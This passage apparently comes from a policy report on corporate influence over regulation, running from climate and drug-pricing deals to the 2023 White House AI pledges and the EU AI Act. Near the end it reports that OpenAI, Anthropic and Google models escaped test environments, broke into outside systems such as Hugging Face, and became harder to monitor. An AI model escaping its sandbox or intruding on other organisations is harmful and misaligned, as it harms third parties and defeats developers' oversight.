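| 3 | 3 | 32 | 841 | 841 |
| 3 | 6 | 33 | 900 | 729 |
| 3 | 12 | 35 | 1,024 | 529 |

A gains only if the rule adds more than twice as much to B's costs as to A's. With a smaller advantage, A's direct cost of complying outweighs its extra sales. Customers pay more whenever there is a rule, so A's support for it is no evidence either way about whether the public benefits.

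Aluminium producers disagreed over the 2009 climate bill, which would have made electricity from coal more expensive, because they relied on different sources of power. Alcoa, which had long-term hydroelectric contracts covering nearly 70% of its smelting, supported the bill. Its competitor Noranda had a single smelter, supplied by a utility that relied almost entirely on coal, and threatened to move to Mexico if the bill passed. In Colorado, the power company Xcel opposed a renewable energy requirement that voters approved in 2004. After discovering that the rule hurt rivals with older gas plants far more than it hurt Xcel, the company joined a successful campaign for a stricter requirement in 2007.

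Kennard also tested the argument on publicly traded companies and found that those whose competitors were in places that depended on coal were more likely to lobby for the climate bill. When competitors' exposure was one standard deviation higher, the probability of supportive lobbying was about 70% above the base rate. Kennard acknowledges that this is only a correlation. However, a company's own exposure to coal had no clear relationship with its support, as one would expect if relative costs matter more than absolute ones.

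In *How foes become allies*, Vormedal and Meckling (2023) argue that companies can move from opposing regulation to supporting it over several rounds of policymaking. DuPont and Xcel did so after a first round of rules had changed their markets. Companies can also seek protection from cleaner competitors. The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours, a DuPont spinoff, asked the EPA to ensure a "level playing field" against makers of natural refrigerants.

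A safety-focused developer that already tests its models extensively would pay less to comply with a testing law than a rival that does not. Its support for the law could therefore be both sincere and profitable. Officials can assess whether the law would reduce the danger, whatever the developer's motive. The Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer even though DuPont expected to make money from the end of CFCs.

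### The climate coalition that drafted its own law

In January 2007 large companies and environmental organisations launched the US Climate Action Partnership, or USCAP, to negotiate a climate law among themselves before asking Congress to pass it. Members included Alcoa, BP, Duke Energy and the Environmental Defense Fund. They paid annual dues of $100,000, and their chief executives took part in the bargaining.

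USCAP proposed cap and trade, under which the government would limit total greenhouse gas emissions and issue allowances to emit that companies could trade. Reducing the number of allowances over time would force emissions down, and trading would let the cuts happen where they cost least. Most of the bargaining was over how many free allowances each industry would get. After two years of talks, 26 corporations and five environmental groups released a blueprint on 15 January 2009, according to NRDC's *Business and Environmental Leaders Release Landmark Blueprint for Climate Protection Legislation* (2009). The plan aimed to cut emissions to 80% below their 2005 level by 2050.

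Representatives Henry Waxman and Ed Markey based their bill on the blueprint. The House passed it on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. In the Senate, supporters needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the procedure that lets a minority block a bill. They never came close, and in July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up without a vote.

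The coalition had already begun to break up. BP, ConocoPhillips and the equipment maker Caterpillar left in February 2010. A BP spokesman told AFP (*Companies leave US climate coalition*, 2010) that concessions to the coal industry, intended to win lawmakers' support, would leave demand for natural gas flat or falling for 10 to 15 years. Kennard's model offers an explanation. If a law gives the companies with the highest costs enough help, the companies with lower costs lose the advantage that made them support it and may withdraw their support.

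Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that insider bargaining failed because nobody had organised enough public support behind it. She traces part of the failure to unequal commitments within the USCAP coalition. A company could negotiate favourable terms in the coalition while its trade association lobbied against the same bill. Environmental groups needed a deal and had to defend what they had agreed, so they kept accepting free allowances and other concessions to polluters. They also relied on business leaders to win Republican senators' support, which did not come.

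Her main comparison is with health reform, which Congress was considering at the same time and passed in March 2010. Health reformers built Health Care for America Now, a network of unions and community groups that pressed members of Congress in their own districts. The network raised $47 million in all. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection alone had $80 million to $100 million a year, but the climate campaigners put most of their public effort into general advertising about jobs and energy. In a May 2009 poll, only 24% of respondents said they understood the term "cap and trade". Opponents called it "cap and tax" and claimed it could cost a family up to $3,100 a year.

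The difference mattered most in January 2010, when a Republican won a special Senate election in Massachusetts and deprived Democrats of their 60th vote. Skocpol argues that the health network kept frightened Democrats working to pass the health bill, even after they dropped the government-run insurance option the network had campaigned for. No comparable network was pushing for the climate bill.

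Eric Pooley of the Environmental Defense Fund replied in the environmental magazine Grist that USCAP was the main reason the bill had passed the House. He wrote that the campaigners had always planned to combine insider bargaining with public pressure but had failed in the execution. He also blamed the oil industry's money and President Obama's decision to put health care first. Pooley had a stake in the debate as an officer of one of USCAP's leading members, but he had also interviewed its leaders for a book during the campaign.

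Joe Romm, a climate blogger, objected more specifically in Grist that Democrats could have tried to pass the bill through budget reconciliation, which requires only 51 votes. Citing Pooley's book, Romm wrote that Reid raised the idea in March 2009 with Fred Krupp, head of the Environmental Defense Fund, and Jim Rogers, head of Duke Energy, and that they argued against it. Rogers thought the 60-vote requirement would ensure that the bill met his specifications. If Romm is right, USCAP's influence did help to defeat the bill, though not in the way Skocpol describes, because a USCAP member put the bill's terms ahead of its chances of passing. Skocpol answered in Grist that more than two dozen Democrats voted in April 2009 to rule out using reconciliation for climate legislation, so Reid may never have been able to use it.

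David Roberts, another writer at Grist, made the most damaging reply to her comparison. He agreed that Republican opposition had doomed the insider strategy, but pointed out that the health network had not won over a single Republican. It only had to hold together Democrats who already wanted a health bill. A climate campaign would have had to convert Republicans or coal-state Democrats, which would have taken a far larger movement. Later research gives Skocpol some support on this point. *Who Governs Climate Change?* finds that House members from districts with more carbon-intensive companies were less likely to vote for the bill, but that mobilised public opinion could weaken the influence of local business.

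The record supports Skocpol's diagnosis better than her remedy. Private bargaining produced a detailed text and contributed to a narrow House majority, but it could not win over 60 senators. It is unknown whether an organised public could have done so. Two years of negotiation left nothing durable. USCAP's members had made promises only to one another and could leave when the terms stopped suiting them.

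### The drug industry's deal with the White House

In his 2008 campaign, Barack Obama ran a television advertisement attacking Billy Tauzin, the drug industry's chief lobbyist. *The Legacy of Billy Tauzin* (Sunlight Foundation, 2010) recounts how Tauzin, as a congressman, had shaped the 2003 law that added prescription drugs to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. The law also barred Medicare from negotiating drug prices. Tauzin then went to work for the industry's trade association, PhRMA. In 2009 the new administration negotiated with him because it needed money for health reform and wanted to avoid a fight with the drug companies.

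The White House first sought $120 billion in concessions from drug companies, according to emails released by a House committee in 2012 and described by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. It settled for $80 billion over ten years. Much of the public attention went to a 50% discount on brand-name drugs for patients in the "doughnut hole", a gap in Medicare's coverage. Talking Points Memo's *Newly Released Emails Reveal Details Of Obama's 2009 Deal With PhRMA* reports that the White House had threatened to support compulsory rebates on Medicare drugs if the industry held out. One person at a drug company doubted that the Senate had the votes, but the companies' chief executives approved the deal by 17 June.

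Senator Max Baucus announced the $80 billion on 20 June, and the White House celebrated it two days later. Neither told the public what the industry would get in return. On 7 July Tauzin and five chief executives went to the White House to strengthen the administration's support, and BioCentury's *PhRMA meets White House on $80B deal* (2009) reported the meeting the same week.

The other half of the bargain became public in August. Hamburger (2009), in *Obama gives powerful drug lobby a seat at healthcare table*, reported on the industry's new partnership with the White House. A House bill would have let the government negotiate prices and demand further rebates. Drug lobbyists feared that Congress would ignore the secret deal, so they insisted that the White House acknowledge its promise openly. On 5 August officials assured them that the White House would block attempts to take more than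 $80 billion from the industry. KFF Health News' *Obama To Drug Industry* summarises the *New York Times* report that made this public.

The two sides still disagreed about what the deal covered. The Los Angeles Times' *White House deal with drug firms draws flak* reported that by 14 August the White House was saying Medicare price negotiation had not explicitly come up in the talks, while the industry treated protection from it as an underlying assumption. A fuller account appeared only in 2012, in a memo by the House committee's Republican staff, which the blog Truth on Target (2012) reproduced. According to the memo, the White House and Baucus had agreed that the law would include neither price controls nor a government-run Medicare drug plan. The memo also said a White House official had told PhRMA that the administration would oppose new drug imports because of "how constructive" the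 association had been.

The Republican staff had a political reason to make the deal look bad. Democrats on the committee responded with their own memo, quoted in The Washington Times (2012). They did not dispute that a deal existed, but they called the investigation one-sided, argued that presidents had always sought industry support for major laws, and noted that the final legislation had changed the $80 billion deal.

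PhRMA also supported the administration's public campaign for the health bill in exchange for the protection it negotiated privately. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Emails Show White House Helped Create Third-Party Advertising Initiative* describes industry-funded groups that advertised in favour of the bill with White House involvement.

Secrecy hurt both sides. Raúl Grijalva, a leader of progressive Democrats in the House, complained that "perhaps the deal has already been cut" while Congress was still debating, according to California Healthline's *White House Stands Up for Deal on Cost Savings*. Obama had promised as a candidate to let Medicare negotiate prices, and the fact-checking site PolitiFact rated that promise stalled. PhRMA angered its traditional Republican allies. John Boehner, their leader in the House, compared the White House to a school bully and told Tauzin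 that "cutting a deal with the bully is a different story" from handing over lunch money.

The Affordable Care Act became law in March 2010 without a provision for negotiating drug prices. It made the discount a statutory programme, and companies had to take part if they wanted their drugs covered. The White House's promise about what it would support had no legal force, and the next president could disregard it.

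The protection nevertheless remained intact until August 2022, when Joe Biden, Obama's former vice president, signed the Inflation Reduction Act, which ended part of it. Democrats passed the Act through budget reconciliation with no Republican votes, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke a tie in the Senate. The law allows Medicare to negotiate prices for a limited number of expensive drugs that have been on the market for years without generic competition. The first ten negotiated prices took effect in January 2026. Most drugs, including newer ones, remain outside negotiation. The law also requires companies to pay rebates if they raise Medicare drug prices faster than inflation.

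The deal explains only part of the thirteen years. The ban on negotiation was already in the 2003 statute, so removing it required a new law. The deal mattered most in 2009 and 2010, when Democrats controlled both houses of Congress but opposition from the White House made removal much less likely. After that, divided government and Republican resistance would probably have kept the ban in place anyway. The industry's side of the bargain also changed in 2018, when Congress raised the discount that drug companies had to give patients in the coverage gap from 50% to 70%.

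## The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and there is no sign that they received any promises in return. In 2009, by contrast, the White House announced what drug companies would give up but not what it had promised them. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists the AI companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

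### How the companies came to sign

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months it had made AI a public issue. In May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google's parent company, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. That month Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most powerful models. He and Amodei also signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

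The July commitments did not require licences or give the government power to stop a release, so they were weaker than what Altman had publicly asked for. It is unclear whether OpenAI pressed for licensing in private, or which side wrote the first draft.

*White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) reports that executives from all seven companies, including Amodei, met President Biden privately. That meeting cannot have settled the terms, because a White House official had already briefed reporters the day before, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*. The official said the administration had consulted other governments, including those of Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Harris also met civil rights, labour and consumer groups that month, but only companies signed the commitments.

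Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple followed in July 2024. They accepted essentially the text that the first seven had agreed, with one useful change. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than those then available, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, so a company some way behind the leaders could have signed it and had no obligations for years. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

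### What they promised

The companies made eight commitments. The first was to red-team models before release, which means having testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The testers were to include outside experts as well as company staff, and the tests were to cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, bias, and whether a model could copy itself. The second was to "work toward" sharing information about risks with governments and other companies.

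Two commitments concerned security. Companies would protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals them can run the model. This included limiting access to staff who needed it and setting up a programme to detect insider threats. The companies would also offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported weaknesses.

The other four concerned public trust. Companies would develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated sound and images, but not text. They would publish reports on their models' capabilities, limitations and testing. The last two, on researching societal risks and using AI to address society's "greatest challenges", were so broad that it is hard to imagine a large company failing them outright.

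AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight. But the White House created no mechanism to check whether anyone complied.

### How well the companies kept their word

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from the outside whether companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken from the text's wording, and scored each of the 16 companies 1 or 0 on every indicator. A company got a 1 only if it had itself published enough evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairings of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the vagueness of the commitments.

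The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only months before, came last with 13%. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | 0 |
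| Information sharing | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Bounties for outside reports | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

The last row has two values because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir, which gets no points for weight security in the text but full marks in the score tables. Weight security is the weakest area with either value.

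Some of the better scores are less impressive than they look. Half of the companies passed most of the watermarking test because they did not make models that generate sound or images, though those that did still averaged 84%. Every company got a point for joining a safety forum because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a new government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had agreed to let the institute test their models.

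The study measures what companies disclosed, which can differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required publication, and a company has good reasons not to describe in detail how it guards its model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that companies could disclose more without helping a thief. Large companies probably also score better simply because they have staff to write safety reports.

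The scores also cannot show that the pledges changed anyone's behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. OpenAI, for example, had described outside red-teaming of GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it promised to do such testing. Measuring the effect of the pledges would require knowing what each company was doing in early 2023 and what it changed afterwards.

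The journalist Melissa Heikkilä did an earlier check for MIT Technology Review in 2024, relying on what six of the first seven companies told her. Wang and colleagues report that she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on information sharing and reporting. The two assessments used different evidence but agree fairly well about where the companies did little.

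### The executive order and its end

The administration presented the pledges as a first step. In its fact sheet for the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the White House promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, probably more than anyone had used at that point, had to tell the government about the training, their protection of the weights and their red-team test results. For the largest future models, this turned part of a promise to "work toward" sharing information into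 a legal duty. The order did not set a standard that a model had to pass.

The White House was already writing the order when it announced the pledges, so both probably came out of the same policy effort. This duty therefore can't simply be credited to the companies' cooperation.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly. A final regulation would have been harder to remove than the order, but the department had not completed it when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. He revoked the order that day, as his party's platform had promised. Congress had not passed the legislation mentioned in the fact sheet, so nothing else required the reports.

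### The testing agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had set up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed its own memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave the institute access to new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The companies agreed to this voluntarily, and the institute could not block a model it thought dangerous.

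These agreements survived when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the name. Trump's AI Action Plan then directed the centre to work with American developers on security risks, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*.

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the last of which had never signed the 2023 pledges. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships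 were "ongoing" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The centre had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan, but its announcement did not list the changed terms.

The centre itself did less well. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the government hired and fired one director within days in April. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST has been filling in since. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

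It also became harder for outsiders to learn what the tests found. In June, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The halt was not total. NIST has since listed an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released that August, and draft guidance, open for comment until February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps its users.

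An executive order of June 2026 moved part of the testing to a separate, classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. Participating developers are asked to give the government certain models for up to 30 days before first releasing them to selected partners. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. She proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from developers, act as independent assessors. The White House completed its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

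By October the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's page on the centre, its tasks still include voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. They also include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics fear this will let politics soften the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

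### Why the agreements outlasted the order

The reporting duty ended with the administration that created it, even though it was the only one of the measures that companies had to obey. The pledges, the testing agreements and the institute continued, at least formally, so legal strength does not explain which measures lasted.

Trump could end the duty with a signature, and doing so kept a public promise to his supporters. He had nothing comparable to gain from ending the agreements, which were little known, applied only to companies that agreed to them, and gave officials an early look at technology that mattered to national security. The new administration kept this access but changed its purpose. The companies kept a working relationship with the government, though it is hard to say how much they valued it compared with avoiding a stricter rule.

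Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, announced a smaller research partnership with the institute in February 2025, just after the change of president. It too has continued through both name changes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the partnership's first product came out that October, a set of 600 questions on a subject the government chose, chemistry with both beneficial and harmful uses.

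Nobody withdrew the 2023 pledges, as Wang and colleagues point out, but a company can ignore a promise that no one monitors without formally withdrawing it. None of these measures is a durable commitment. The testing agreements come closest, since they survived a change of officials, but participation remains voluntary. Events in Britain suggest how voluntary testing could fail. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports in September that both companies would not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to new models. For Anthropic, it was the second such refusal in a month.

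### Whether pledges lead to law or replace it

The case for pledges is that they let companies and officials try out a rule before anyone has to write it into law. The 2023 text supports this reading, since it was explicitly temporary and the executive order followed in just over three months. The order also addressed some of the same issues, particularly red-teaming, weight security and information sharing. The testing agreements then gave the government practice at evaluating models, which it would need to enforce a stricter law.

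The argument against the commitments is that a signing ceremony can make a problem look solved. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of action while a company changes nothing. Politicians can then claim success without passing a bill, and companies can argue that regulation would duplicate what they already do. When DuPont made its early promise to stop making CFCs if the science required it, it also asked Congress to wait. The AI companies made no such request in their commitments, but a pledge can reduce the pressure for a law even when companies don't ask for a delay.

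The federal record better supports the sceptics. Congress did not pass the promised legislation before Biden left office, and in September 2026 Trump turned to another voluntary accord, again without saying how he would monitor it. But most proposals in Congress fail, so the missing law is weak evidence that the pledges prevented one. The pledges also did not stop California and New York from requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, which the companies had partly promised to do in 2023. Showing that the pledges helped those laws pass would require evidence from the legislators who drafted them.

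## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

When the White House asked AI companies for pledges in 2023, the European Union was close to passing a law on AI, while Congress was not. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, were working on changes to it. A company lobbying in Brussels could hope to shape the rules but had little prospect of avoiding them altogether.

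### What OpenAI asked for in private

The Commission's proposal placed its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. During 2022, some legislators wanted to treat general-purpose systems, which can do many different tasks, as high-risk regardless of how customers used them. OpenAI lobbied against this. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described Commission documents that TIME magazine obtained through freedom of information requests.

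Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the official record, the employees worried that the law would count general-purpose systems as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees did not say what good regulation would look like. In September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper with more specific requests. The table compares the main requests with the text Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 and the law the EU adopted in 2024.

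| OpenAI's request | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Law adopted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Granted, with a short list of separate duties for powerful models | Granted, with separate duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most powerful |
| Drop an amendment making systems high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work | Granted | Granted, though AI-generated content must carry a machine-readable mark |
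| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | An exemption for systems with no material effect on human decisions | A similar exemption, except for systems that profile people |

OpenAI also wanted to be able to update its systems for safety reasons without first waiting for a long official assessment, a reasonable aim when a company finds a flaw.

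The 2024 law still regulates general-purpose models. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is among the most powerful if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order.

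Before TIME published the documents, Altman had spent a month touring world capitals and calling for global regulation. OpenAI told the magazine that European policymakers had asked for its views in 2022, and that it had explained how it deployed systems like GPT-3 safely and commented on the draft at the time. It also said it supported the separate category for powerful models. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now was unconvinced and summarised the white paper's message as "trust us to self-regulate".

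The gap between the public and private positions is somewhat narrower than it looks. OpenAI wrote the white paper before it released ChatGPT and about eight months before Altman asked American senators for a licensing agency. A company can consistently want licences for the most powerful models and light rules for a tool that drafts job descriptions. Altman also voiced some of his opposition publicly. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat. The white paper's suggestion that OpenAI's own precautions should keep its systems out of the high-risk category is harder to defend, because making those precautions compulsory should have added little burden if they were as good as the company said.

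OpenAI's influence on the outcome is also uncertain. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for much the same thing, and the documents do not show whose arguments persuaded legislators. Governments influenced the outcome too. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving powerful models to codes of conduct, but Parliament insisted on binding duties. Private lobbying changed which rules applied to OpenAI, but those rules remained binding, unlike the pledge OpenAI had signed in Washington in July 2023.

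### Who wrote the details

The Act states model providers' duties in general terms and leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties apply either way. A provider that doesn't sign has to prove compliance by other means, as Agence Europe's *‘General-Purpose AI Code of Practice’ unveiled in extremis by European Commission* explains.

Drafting of the code began in September 2024. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society contributed through four working groups. Thirteen independent experts led the groups and wrote the text.

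Developers had better access than most other participants. The Commission invited them to separate workshops with the experts drafting the code, while others mainly sent written comments and attended large online meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages", as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies that the two groups said had privileged access. Nemitz and Oueslati add that the Commission gave a few leading American companies further access near the end of the drafting. Officials had a practical reason to consult developers separately, since the companies know how they test their models, but doing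 so also let companies argue over the code's wording with the people writing it.

The same campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman alleging conflicts of interest at the consultancies the Commission had hired to help with the drafting, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025).

Some companies used their access to oppose much of the text. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The American government also wrote to the Commission to object to the code.

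The second draft of the safety chapter, from December 2024, would have made developers of the most powerful models assess five kinds of danger: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, loss of human oversight and large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, from March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. The Commission's announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), described it as more streamlined. The final text of 10 July 2025 cut the number of safety commitments from 16 to 10, partly by merging them. It again required companies to look for risks to fundamental rights, but named only the other four dangers as ones every signatory must assess.

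The text became lighter after companies complained, which fits the campaigners' account. But the final code still required outside evaluation of many powerful models, with exceptions, despite objections from industry lobbyists. The experts also had other reasons to shorten a long document. The drafts cannot show how much of the change was due to lobbying.

### Who signed

A day after the code appeared, OpenAI, Google and Meta were still undecided, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. OpenAI and Google soon signed, as did Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, cited "legal uncertainties" and said the code's measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.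 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and criticised the copyright provisions as overreach.

Signing the code was weak evidence that a developer sincerely cared about safety. The Commission offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to Digital Watch's *EU confirms AI Act rollout and releases GPAI Code of Practice*, and the duties behind the code bound everyone anyway. xAI's choice to sign only the safety chapter also suggests that this chapter was not the most burdensome part for every company. Officials might have learned more about developers' sincerity from what each company had asked the drafters to remove.

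### The rules that slipped and the rules that did not

In July 2025 more than 40 European businesses, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly called for a two-year pause in the Act. American technology companies also wanted delays. The Commission refused "at this time", in the words of IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, which noted that a wider revision of EU digital rules might still reopen the question.

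In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. They postponed the rules for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. The Commission's main public reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This was true, but businesses had also made this argument, so it is unclear how much they influenced the Commission.

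The amendments did not delay the duties on general-purpose models. They gave more authority to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models. The office is now solely responsible for overseeing systems that a company builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Frontier developers may still benefit from the delay to the high-risk rules if their customers use AI for hiring, education or other high-risk purposes.

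The AI Act is closer to a durable commitment than anything the White House obtained in 2023. It is a statute that carries fines, and it survived a European election and a new Commission in 2024. The Digital Omnibus shows that legislators can weaken a durable law without repealing it, by postponing when it applies. Safety-focused developers deserve little credit for the law's existence, because the Commission proposed it long before ChatGPT made AI a major public issue, and OpenAI's known requests were mostly for exemptions.

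### Whether cooperation earned leniency

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also order a company to take a model off the European market. The rules become enforceable only in August 2027 for models already on sale before August 2025. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

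During the year before, the AI Office was fairly gentle with companies. It held technical discussions with providers about their safety practices, and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, calls its approach "very cooperative". He is a lawyer who represents providers, so he saw this first-hand but is not neutral.

The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. They covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and the monitoring of released models, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that some developers had not received a request because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them for months. She did not say which companies these were or whether they had signed the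 code. Leaving them out was not necessarily lenient, since the Commission may already have had the information from those talks.

In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, Gao reports.

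Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission later asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

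On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies to its requests.

Signing the code clearly did not make either company immune, and it is harder to tell whether it helped them at all. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google, another signatory, said in September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test. Bloomberg's report concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps because Google disclosed its incident later than they did. Any benefit from signing could also come later, when the Commission sets a fine, because the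 Act requires it to take a company's commitments under the code into account.

The investigations may fail whether or not a developer signed the code, because the Act exempts research and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers testing before release. If they are right, a developer could be fined over a model it has released, but not over one that breaks into another company's computers during a test before release. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

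Critics of the AI Office also worry that it relies too much on what companies tell it. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full powers, including fines and removal from the market.

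### What the public can find out

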